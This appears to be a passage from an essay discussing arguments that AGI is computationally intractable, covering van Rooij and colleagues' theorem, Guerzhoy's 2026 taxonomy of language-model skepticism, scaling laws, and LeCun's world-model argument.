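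Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if physical processes produced language users, and producing them is intractable under the usual assumption about NP-hard problems, then either that assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Given Shulman and Bostrom's point about luck, our existence doesn't rule out the second possibility, but Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt the assumption.

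But Guerzhoy's own objection to the proof suggests a simpler answer. Producing language users may have been a tractable case of a problem that is intractable in general, just as some SAT formulas are easy to solve. In that case, we can't infer anything about NP-hard problems from evolution, and we can keep the usual assumption.

### If the proof fails

Even without a proof of intractability, van Rooij and colleagues can say that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a tractable method that provably finds it. That is fair, but someone who only thinks AGI is likely doesn't need such a proof, and the developers of the 2012 ImageNet network didn't have one either.

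Their warning about using AI as a model of the mind doesn't depend on the theorem. Two programs can sort the same list in different ways, and likewise a machine that behaves like a person may not think like one. This matters to psychologists who want to replace human volunteers with a chatbot.

The theorem, read correctly, also supports a more limited doubt about compute, which is that no feasible amount will let a single method learn everything. Scaling can therefore work only if the method's biases suit the problem. Scaling laws show that transformers suit predicting human text remarkably well, but experiments are needed to determine whether they suit everything else that general intelligence requires.

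Guerzhoy sorted the best-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they propose, and found that a surprising number are about whether a model can learn an ability from a feasible amount of data. He puts LeCun's argument about world models in this group. A large enough network could in principle represent a world model, so the question is whether the network can learn one from text alone. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever builds a machine with human-level language, it will be before anyone proves that this is possible.
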